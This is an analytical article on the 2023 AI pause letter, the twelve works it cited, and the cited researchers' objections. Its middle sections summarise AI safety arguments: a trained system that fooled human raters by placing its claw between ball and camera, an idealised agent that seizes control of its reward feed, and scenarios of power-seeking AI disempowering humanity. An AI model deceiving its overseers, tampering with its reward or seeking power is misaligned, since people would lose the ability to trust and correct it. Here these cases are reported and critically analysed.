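# Researchers' objections to how the 2023 AI pause letter cited their work

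## The pause letter and the four researchers who objected

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter begins with a claim about the risks of AI, for which the institute cited twelve books and papers in a footnote. Within days, researchers who had written two of the twelve works objected in public. Some complained that the institute had cited them for roughly the opposite of what they had written. Others mostly criticised the letter rather than the footnote. News reports did not separate these complaints, but misusing a source is a fault, while pressing for priorities that the source's author rejects may not be.

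### The institute and its letter

The Future of Life Institute's board members launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, according to the institute's *Our history*. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist at MIT. The institute aims to steer technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks", according to its *Our mission*. It also wants to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. It works on advanced AI, military uses of AI and nuclear war.

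Headlines about the letter focused on Elon Musk, who signed it and had given money to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Finances* says Musk funded an early programme of AI safety research grants soon after the institute was founded, and Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* put his 2015 donation at $10 million. The largest donor "by far", however, is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift created the endowment that the institute still draws on. The institute spent about $46 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities, and it accepts nothing from AI companies.

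OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), it impressed users with its range, from conversation to composing songs and summarising long documents.

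The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The drafters wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. The drafters also proposed government policies, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. Kahn (2023) pointed out on the first day of coverage, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*,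 that the drafters had not defined "more powerful".

The dispute over citations concerns the letter's opening sentence, which is about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". The drafters wrote that such systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and added the phrase "as shown by extensive research". The footnote attached to the word "research" lists the twelve works. A second footnote cites press coverage of the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind to support the claim that leading laboratories acknowledge the risks. The cited authors, who wrote the twelve works, are a different group from the signatories, who signed the letter, though a few people belong to both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, signed the letter and wrote one of the works.

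The letter does not define human-competitive intelligence. The drafters wrote that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", which suggests that they had something close to GPT-4 in mind. A few lines later they asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace them. Such systems would be much more capable, and are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The drafters used that term only once in the body of the letter, when referring to a statement by OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, described AGI as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a slightly higher bar than the usual definition.

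### Two research communities

Two main communities research the harms of AI. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms from systems already in use, such as bias, the exploitation of the workers who filter a system's outputs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. AI safety researchers mainly study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and how to prevent that. The Future of Life Institute has belonged to the AI safety community since it made its first grants in 2015.

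The first work in the footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," comes from the first community. It is a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Three of its authors were among the four objectors Reuters counted. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led AI ethics at Google, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Margaret Mitchell had also overseen ethical AI research at Google and by 2023 was chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. Another author, Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, joined the three in a public statement.

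Shiri Dori-Hacohen, the remaining objector, was an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut and a co-author of "Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor", a 2022 paper that also appears in the footnote. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, but is not itself one. Her profile on Qwoted, a website for press contacts, gives her subjects as threats to online information and the "sociotechnical AI alignment problem", alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It also lists a prize for AI risk analysis from a workshop on machine learning safety. Given her background, the dispute does not divide neatly between ethics researchers and safety researchers, although many people at the time described it that way.

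### From 22 to 31 March

Sources disagree by almost a week about when the letter came out. The letter is dated 22 March, and the institute has kept to that date. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a retrospective by the institute's executive director, marked the anniversary on 22 March 2024. But Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote that the letter was published on Tuesday 28 March, Vice also reported that it came out that Tuesday, and the first reports by Kahn and Reuters date from the 29th. Kelly's CNN story, *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*, placed it "just two weeks after" the announcement of GPT-4, which also points to the 28th.

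An embargo probably explains part of the gap. People who receive a text under embargo agree not to share it before a set time. The institute admitted in its FAQ that someone had shared the letter on social media too early, and Gorrell reported in *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that false signatures had appeared on it before the embargo lifted. It is safest to treat 22 March as the date on the document and 28 and 29 March as when the wider public first saw it.

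Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on the 29th. The institute's total was 27,565 on 5 May, and Aguirre later put it above 30,000.

Bender responded on 29 March in a series of Twitter posts, and Kahn added her words to his story the same day. She wrote that she and her co-authors had warned against a headlong rush to larger language models. But the harms they described, she wrote, were about people concentrating power in their own hands, systems of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one, and had nothing to do with AI being "too powerful". Vice reported her as saying that the letter misused her research.

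Gebru made the bluntest complaint about the footnote citation in a post of 30 March, which ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* reproduced. She wrote that one of the paper's main points was that *claiming* human-competitive intelligence for large language models does great harm. The drafters had cited the paper, she said, and yet "basically say the opposite of what we say".

Three documents followed on Friday 31 March, including the Reuters report that gave the episode its name and a joint statement by Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement mentioned their paper twice, once to say that they had already proposed some of the letter's recommendations in it, including watermarking, and once to repeat its warning against language that makes machines sound like people. They argued that "fearmongering and AI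 hype" drowned out the sensible proposals and that the drafters had addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the taking of data. They did not accuse the institute of misquoting them. They called for regulation that would force companies to document their training data and make them accountable for what their products put out.

They also called the institute "longtermist". Moorhouse (2021), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermists often give great weight to preventing extinction because so many people might live in the future. But people who aren't longtermists can also worry about AI, for example because they expect a catastrophe within twenty years that would harm people alive today.

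Critics in 2023 used "longtermism" to mean something more extravagant. Gebru and colleagues associated it with space colonies and trillions of digital people, Vice called it "a kind of secular religion", and a picture caption in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* described longtermists as pursuing a "techno-utopia" by whatever means necessary. The Future of Life Institute rejects the label. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it denies any affiliation with longtermism or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This leaves open how far the institute shares longtermists' concerns. Its *About us* page mentions people "who have yet to be born" and catastrophes that could bring humanity to "the brink of extinction", but one need not be a longtermist to care about either.

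The third document of that Friday was the institute's FAQ about the letter, which addressed several criticisms of it. The FAQ's writers said that they were "absolutely not" indifferent to present harms, among which they listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. They defended the assumption that AGI was possible and might come sooner than many people expected, but acknowledged that they could be wrong. The FAQ covers signatories who had hedged their support and people who denied having signed, but it has no entry on the authors cited in the letter, including those who had not agreed to it.

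### What "disown" covered

The Reuters report *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* made the objections widely known. Reuters used milder wording in the first line than in the headline, writing that four experts had "expressed concern after their work was cited". The four were Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and Dori-Hacohen.

"Disown" is an odd word for what they did. People normally disown a campaign they had some part in, and there is no sign that any of the four did. The word also fits Mitchell's remarks to Reuters poorly, because it suggests a single grievance, that the institute had borrowed their authority for a claim they rejected. Neither of the complaints she made was about the footnote. She said that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the drafters had taken questionable ideas for granted and so promoted priorities that suited the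 institute's supporters. In its FAQ, the institute partly answered the first complaint. It said that the computation that goes into a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no figure for that threshold.

Gebru and Bender had both made specific complaints about how the institute used their paper, but Reuters left these out. It reported only that the two had criticised the letter on Twitter and that Bender had called some of its claims "unhinged". Anyone who read only this story would have missed the best evidence for its headline.

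Dori-Hacohen objected to the citation. Her paper concerned AI already in use and its effects on decisions about threats such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks." She also complained that other serious risks did not get the same "Hollywood-level attention", and she found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning against misinformation, given what had happened to Twitter since he bought it. Her Qwoted profile nevertheless lists the citation among her credentials, next to the prize.

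Reuters also corrected its reporting behind the other half of the headline, "Musk-backed". It had at first described the Musk Foundation as the institute's primary donor and later changed this to "a major donor". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter.

The cited authors were divided over the letter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in California, had co-written another of the twelve cited works, and he stood by the letter when Reuters asked him. Several of the letter's best-known critics had no work in the footnote, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who shared Bender's complaint about hype, and Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who thought the moratorium "a terrible idea". Tegmark responded to the cited authors in the same Reuters story, saying that citing people meant claiming their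 agreement with only one sentence.

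## What the opening sentence says and what its twelve sources show

If citing people claims their agreement with only one sentence, as Tegmark told Reuters, then that sentence's wording matters a good deal. Its claim about the "profound risks" of AI with "human-competitive intelligence" is fairly easy to support. It is much harder to support the added phrase "as shown by extensive research", and most of the trouble with the footnote comes from the word "shown".

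### What a source would need to contain

To be relevant, a source must discuss AI that rivals people at a wide range of tasks. Evidence about weaker systems can help, but only with some reason to think the harm will persist as systems improve. Works about machines far beyond human ability need a similar argument, because the danger they describe may come from an advantage over people that a merely competitive system would not have.

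People disagreed about whether GPT-4 already had the "human-competitive intelligence" that the opening sentence describes. The drafters wrote that current systems were "now becoming" human-competitive, while the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that they were "already" so at many tasks. As evidence, the letter's third footnote cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", by Microsoft researchers who had tested an early version of the model. Bender mocked both on Twitter, calling the report advertising copy and the Microsoft paper speculative fiction. She had a point, because neither source was independent. OpenAI had built GPT-4, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and the technical report gave almost no detail about how the model was trained. But a conflict of interest doesn't show that the two companies were wrong about what GPT-4 could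 do, and anyone who paid for ChatGPT could try it.

The claim is modest because the drafters wrote that AI "can pose" a risk, and a risk is itself only a possibility of harm. To support it, a source just has to describe a believable way AI could cause harm grave enough to count as "profound". "Society and humanity" covers both harms to society, such as biased software and lost jobs, and harms to humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. The list as a whole has to cover both kinds, but no single source has to.

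"Shown" is a much stronger claim. Readers told that research has shown something expect findings, or at least a proof from premises that few people would contest. "Extensive" implies that many researchers reached the conclusion more or less independently. The drafters added that top laboratories acknowledge the risks. Their second footnote cites an ABC News report of 16 March 2023, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to being "a little bit scared", and a January article in *Time*, in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, urged caution. These articles support the word "acknowledged" for two laboratories, but add no evidence about the risks themselves.

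### Evidence about language models

Two of the ten works whose authors Reuters did not count as objectors deal with large language models of the time. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues catalogued 21 risks in six areas, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use and damage to the quality of jobs. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether it had already occurred in the real world. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, used a later version of this taxonomy as its starting point. In that version, stereotyping, hate speech and worse performance for some languages and social groups count as observed.

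This is about as close as the ten works come to research that has shown harm. But Weidinger and colleagues finished their report in summer 2021, well before GPT-4, and they deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away. They also left out superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it, and his book on that subject is another of the twelve works cited.

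The second work, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), is much closer in time to the letter. It estimated how much of American work large language models could speed up. Three of its four authors worked at or were affiliated with OpenAI. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks from a database of 1,016 occupations. The August 2023 revision estimated that around 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half.

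Workers counted as "affected" in those numbers will not necessarily lose their jobs. "GPTs are GPTs" measures "exposure", which does not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them. An employee who finishes the paperwork in half the time is exposed in this sense, and may welcome the change. The paper also makes no prediction about how quickly employers would adopt the technology. It mentions "serious risks" in passing, but cites other researchers for them, Weidinger among them. It predicts that the economic effects will keep growing "even if we halt the development of new capabilities today", which is if anything a reason to expect less from a pause.

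### Arguments about more capable machines

Four papers and reports on the list concern systems that did not exist in March 2023. The most explicit about its reasoning is by the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who broke the case for worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

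1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect those plans (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it (80%).
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
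4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure subjective and "highly-unstable", and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Even 5% would be a profound risk, so in that respect the report supports the drafters well. But its support is an argument whose premises a reader can reject individually.

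Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, tried to connect such arguments to the way companies actually train AI. (The letter lists only Ngo, the sole author of the first version.) They considered systems that learn from human feedback, where people rate a system's behaviour and training reinforces whatever earns high ratings. They argued that a capable enough system could learn to exploit its raters' blind spots when unlikely to be caught, come to plan towards goals nobody intended, and seek power to reach them.

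They had some evidence for the first part. In one experiment they describe, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw, and it learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. Predicting a loss of human control from this takes a good deal of extrapolation. The authors conceded that nobody had yet cleanly identified the three properties in existing systems, and that direct evidence might be lacking. They argued that waiting for such evidence could leave too little time to respond, because AI was improving faster than anyone's understanding of it and larger systems often behave in new ways.

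They also complained that most earlier writing about the danger was too abstract and had little to do with modern machine learning. Four of the five examples they listed are in the letter's footnote: the books by Bostrom and Russell, Carlsmith's report, and a paper by Michael Cohen and two colleagues. They share the worry about the danger, but their criticism bears on whether these four sources have "shown" it, as the letter says.

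Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that learns what to do from rewards in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter gave a simple version in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a magic box displays a number for how good the world is, and an agent sees the number through a camera and tries to make it as high as possible. All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which one matters, it can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then gets the number on the paper as its reward, and learns that only the number the camera sees matters. From then on, it can always use more energy to guard the camera against anything that might disturb it, including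 people. A sufficiently advanced agent would eventually leave people too little energy to survive.

The reasoning is careful, and the paper discusses several ways to avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people or plan only for the short term. But the conclusion depends on its assumptions. Cohen counts six of them in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he argues that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35%. He describes the agents as "hypothetical" in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

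The fourth paper is by Dan Hendrycks, one of the letter's defenders, and Mantas Mazeika. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a guide to analysing existential risk from AI, and made little attempt to establish how large that risk is. They borrowed tools from safety engineering, such as a rule of thumb that treats risk as

*hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope*.

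"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" suggests that if people lost control of a powerful system, their ability to cope could fall to zero, and the risk would then have no limit. It describes eight hazards, including weapons, deception and people becoming so dependent on machines that they can no longer govern themselves. It calls these hazards "speculative" and describes existential risk from AI as "primarily future-oriented and often thought low probability". It also says that stronger systems will at least amplify existing problems such as disinformation. But it mostly takes for granted that the larger risk deserves attention, and explains how to study it.

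Philosophers still debate the central idea in this literature, that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the case for the idea and present it as holding "under certain assumptions". Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, traces the argument to Bostrom and Carlsmith, among others, and disputes that recent mathematical results establish it. This debate doesn't make the worry unreasonable, but "argued" would have been more accurate than "shown".

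### Four books

The remaining four works are books, three of them from trade publishers and written for general readers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014 (the footnote gives 2016), is about machines that greatly exceed people in almost every field. Bostrom argues that resources and survival would help such a machine achieve nearly any goal, so a badly chosen goal could be fatal to humanity. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, he belongs to a period when researchers thought of AI systems as rational agents and worked out what could go wrong if such agents acted in the real world, although there were none to observe.

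In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that if people give a machine a fixed objective and specify it wrongly, the machine will pursue it at their expense. He prefers machines that remain unsure what people want and keep learning about it. He also describes a "gorilla problem", in which people could come to depend on the choices of a more intelligent species, as gorillas now do. Carlsmith considers a version of this argument with chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

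Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a short story about a company whose AI quietly takes over the world, then discusses jobs, weapons and a range of possible futures, several of them pleasant. Such scenarios can be useful for imagining a risk, but they are not research findings.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) begins with actual failures, such as software that mislabelled photographs of Black people and scores that courts used to predict reoffending. It then covers research on how machines learn goals and the worry that more capable ones will learn the wrong goals. Of the four books, it best supports the word "shown", though mainly for harms from systems that nobody would call human-competitive.

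### What a single footnote conceals

The table lists these works with the two whose authors objected. Here, "show" means the authors present evidence of harm that has happened, "argue" means they give reasons to expect harm, and "assume" means they take the risk as a starting point.

| Work | Kind of work | AI it discusses | Main harms | How the authors treat the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Critical review | Language models up to 2021 | Bias, environmental costs, misleading text | Show some harms, argue for others |
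| Bostrom | Philosophical book | Superintelligence | Extinction, loss of control | Argues |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Theoretical paper | AI in use or expected soon | Worsening of other existential risks | Argue |
| Carlsmith | Philosophical argument | Planning systems that beat the best humans at important tasks | Permanent disempowerment | Argues |
| Christian | Popular book | Systems in use, and research on learning | Unfair decisions, unintended goals | Shows some harms, argues for others |
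| Cohen and colleagues | Theoretical paper | Idealised advanced agent | Extinction | Argue from stated assumptions |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Labour estimate | Models like GPT-4 and software built on them | Possible disruption of work | Measure exposure, which may or may not be harmful |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Guide for researchers | Future "strong AI" | Existential catastrophe | Mostly assume |
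| Ngo and colleagues | Position paper | AGI | Loss of control | Argue |
| Russell | Popular book | Machines more capable than people | Loss of control | Argues |
| Tegmark | Popular book | Present AI to superhuman AI | Job losses, weapons, takeover | Argues, partly through scenarios |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Taxonomy | Language models up to 2021 | 21 social and ethical harms | Show some harms, anticipate others |

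The evidence of actual harm mostly concerns systems that lack the "human-competitive intelligence" the sentence describes. The works on systems that match or surpass people offer arguments rather than evidence of harm. Eloundou and colleagues studied models like GPT-4, which come closest to the sentence's description, but did not measure harm. So none of the twelve sources supports the whole sentence as written.

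A good argument is enough to show that something is possible, and the drafters claimed little more than that. Most of the list would support the sentence if it had read "as many researchers have argued". But the drafters used the language of findings for a list that is mainly arguments, and a reader who checked only the works on language models could easily think that the evidence for present harms was also evidence for the larger ones.

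The drafters attached all twelve works to the single word "research", in alphabetical order, without matching any of them to a particular system or harm, so it is hard to tell what each one supports. This order put the "Stochastic Parrots" paper first, directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These works come from two groups of researchers. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between the groups in the arguments over the letter. Two sentences with a footnote each, one about documented harms from existing models and one about arguments concerning future systems, would have avoided most of the confusion. The Future of Life Institute still lists the same twelve works on its website, under a count of 31,810 signatures.

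### Where the other authors stood

Five of these ten works have at least one author who publicly backed the letter. Hendrycks told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. This argument from caution fits his paper well and does not depend on research findings. Two months later his organisation published its own statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*.

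Unsurprisingly, Russell and Tegmark signed the letter. Tegmark heads the institute, and its staff consulted Russell while writing the letter, according to the FAQ. Their support is therefore little evidence of how outside researchers felt about being cited. Two of the twelve works also came from people close to the letter, so the research behind it looks somewhat less independent than the length of the list suggests.

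Two less famous signatories, Michael Osborne and Zachary Kenton, are more informative. The Future of Life Institute includes both in its selection of prominent signatories. Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, is one of Cohen's co-authors. Kenton, of DeepMind, co-wrote the Weidinger report with 22 others. He had also written about the longer-term risks that the report set aside, so his signature is some evidence that a person could take both kinds of harm seriously and see no conflict with the letter.

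There is little on record about the other five works. In *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?*, Losey (2023) copied out several hundred signatories on 29 March, and Bostrom, Carlsmith, Christian, Eloundou and Ngo are not among them. (The Hutter listed is Frank Hutter of Freiburg, not Cohen's co-author Marcus Hutter.) Absence from the list is weak evidence, because Losey warned that it was incomplete, and Hendrycks isn't on it either, though he defended the letter two days later. Eloundou and Ngo also gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and the pause would have applied to OpenAI's next model, so they may have had reasons for keeping quiet that were unrelated to the footnote.

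Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies bias in AI and the data behind it, co-wrote the Weidinger report with Kenton, but her name does not appear in Losey's copy. Kenton's signature does not show whether the other 22 authors agreed with even the opening sentence.

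## The Stochastic Parrots paper and its authors' complaint

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the first work in the footnote, has four listed authors, all of whom publicly criticised the letter. Gebru accused the drafters of citing the paper while saying the opposite of it. The paper covers much more than its famous metaphor, and her accusation fits some parts of it much better than others.

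### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. They reviewed other researchers' findings, without running experiments of their own, and argued that their field should stop relying on size as the main way to improve language technology. Models were growing quickly. Google's BERT, which the paper dates to 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion in 2021.

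The paper begins with the environmental effects of training large models, citing an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That figure is unusually high because it includes an automated search through many possible designs. The same researchers estimated that training a basic version of BERT once took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues were at least as concerned about who would be harmed. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for their own language, Dhivehi. Money was also a barrier. By one estimate, improving a standard score for English-to-German translation by a tenth of a point cost $150,000 in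 computing, which few universities could afford.

Companies gathered training text from the web in bulk, but Bender and colleagues argued that its size did not make it diverse. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering could make the text even less diverse. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This excluded pornography, but Bender and colleagues thought it must also have excluded much that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Models trained on old text may also keep repeating old attitudes after a social movement has changed how people talk.

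Researchers had already found evidence that models pick up prejudice from such data. BERT associated phrases about disability with negative words, and GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues recommended that teams collect only as much data as they could afford to document. They argued that without documentation, nobody can work out what is wrong with the data or hold anyone responsible for it.

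The part that made the paper famous is about meaning. Bender had argued in earlier work that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model sees only the forms in training, so on this view it has no access to what they mean. Models were scoring well on tests of understanding, but other researchers had removed accidental clues from some of the tests and shown that the models had been relying on those clues. Bender and colleagues concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do such tasks. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely the pieces are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.)

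Readers easily miss this because they are used to text that somebody meant, so they imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions even when there isn't one. The paper traces several harms to this habit. Readers may absorb stereotypes from a model's text and act on them, and later models may train on the same text. Extremists could fill a recruiting forum with imaginary supporters, since a study had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. In 2017, well before GPT-3, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his short post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". Bender and colleagues expected more fluent software to make such errors harder to spot.

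Most of the recommendations are for researchers. They should weigh the financial and environmental costs before starting, consult the people a system might harm, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The field should put less effort into ever larger models. The paper ends with its strongest warning, that applications meant to imitate people believably "bring risk of extreme harms".

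### Google and "Shmargaret Shmitchell"

All the paper's authors except Bender and McMillan-Major worked at Google, where large language models were important to the business. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Google said she had offered to resign and it had accepted. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Both women had also criticised Google over diversity, so the paper may not have been the only reason they left.

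The dispute made *Stochastic Parrots* famous before it was published. Bender's list of the paper's press coverage starts in December 2020, three months before she and her colleagues presented it at a conference. Other researchers have since cited it more than 8,000 times.

The published paper lists four authors. The fourth is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a joke version of Margaret Mitchell's name. According to the acknowledgements, seven people did the work, but their employer made some of them remove their names. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk in Sweden, Bender (2022) named all seven, including Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The paper lists the last three only among the people thanked for their comments. The letter's footnote, which gives the fourth author as Shmitchell, therefore matches the published author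 line.

Two of the four people who objected in 2023 had lost their jobs in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, so it isn't surprising that they cared how others used it.

### Four versions of the complaint

Bender's Twitter posts showed that her complaint was mainly about the kind of risk involved. In *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Computing quoted her describing the letter as "just dripping with AI hype". She accepted that laboratories might be in an out-of-control race, but denied that anyone had developed a "digital mind" or, in Computing's summary, was trying to. The last part is hard to accept as summarised, because OpenAI had said for years that it was aiming for AGI, even if its approach might have been wrong, as Bender believed.

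She also thought the drafters made the models sound more mysterious than they were. In her view, companies could control them by restricting what data they learn from and adding safeguards before release, and outsiders could understand them better if companies disclosed the data and the design. Her argument follows the paper closely, since documentation was one of its main recommendations.

Gebru went further and said the letter reversed the paper's argument. Computing printed a fuller version of her comment, in which she blamed claims of human-competitive intelligence for "one of the biggest harms" of large language models.

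In the joint statement of 31 March, Gebru and colleagues mostly criticized the letter's language and did not object to the citation. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust the output too readily, and blame the software for harm instead of the company that built it. They also objected to the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever AI brings, because the race to build larger systems was a choice that companies had made for profit. They thought academics should not make these decisions alone either. They wanted a say for immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs.

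The statement's authors were unfair to the letter when they wrote that it addressed none of the harms already under way, which they said included the spread of synthetic media. The letter's drafters had warned that machines could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth", as Reuters reported, and had proposed the watermarks that the statement's authors welcomed.

The statement also slightly overstates the paper's contribution by saying it had already proposed watermarking. Bender and colleagues asked whether developers could watermark a model's text so that people could detect it, and whether policy could regulate the use of such models. They raised these questions in a passage about speech recognition, which can help deaf people and might benefit from large models. They cited some earlier work on watermarking but left both questions open.

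Mitchell signed the statement and complained to Reuters that the letter's drafters had treated questionable ideas as given. She did not list the ideas, but one was probably the assumption that language models were on their way to rivalling human intelligence. She added that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The paper's text can help settle only Gebru's complaint and part of Bender's, because Mitchell's objections and the joint statement concern the letter itself.

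### Did the letter say "the opposite"?

Tegmark's defence covers only the letter's opening sentence. The literal opposite of that sentence would be that AI with human-competitive intelligence cannot pose profound risks, and nothing in the paper comes close to that.

The paper supports one part of the sentence well. Bender and colleagues gave many reasons to think that AI can seriously harm society, and their conclusion mentions stereotyping, the growth of extremism and wrongful arrest. Some of this was already happening when they wrote; for example, researchers had measured bias in several models. Other harms, such as automated recruitment by extremists, were predictions. The drafters could have cited the paper without much trouble if they had written only that AI systems can pose profound risks to society.

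The paper doesn't address "humanity" in the sense used in the rest of the letter. It doesn't discuss extinction or people losing control of machines. Its discussion of climate change comes closest, but focuses on the communities that suffer first.

The main conflict between the paper and the letter is over the phrase "human-competitive intelligence," and its extent depends on what the phrase means. If it means understanding things as people do, Bender and colleagues flatly denied that the language models of 2021 had it. If it means performing as well as people at a wide range of tasks, their position is less clear. They acknowledged that models had made "striking gains" on tests of understanding, but complained that the models passed without the understanding the tests were meant to measure. A system like that could still compete with people for work and be dangerous. The letter's drafters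 never defined the phrase, so the paper doesn't contradict it outright.

Bender and colleagues described machine understanding of language as a long-term goal of their field, and feared that large language models were leading researchers "down the garden path" and away from it. They did not say that machines would never understand language. The paper therefore leaves open whether a system that actually rivaled human intelligence would be dangerous, which is the subject of the letter's opening sentence.

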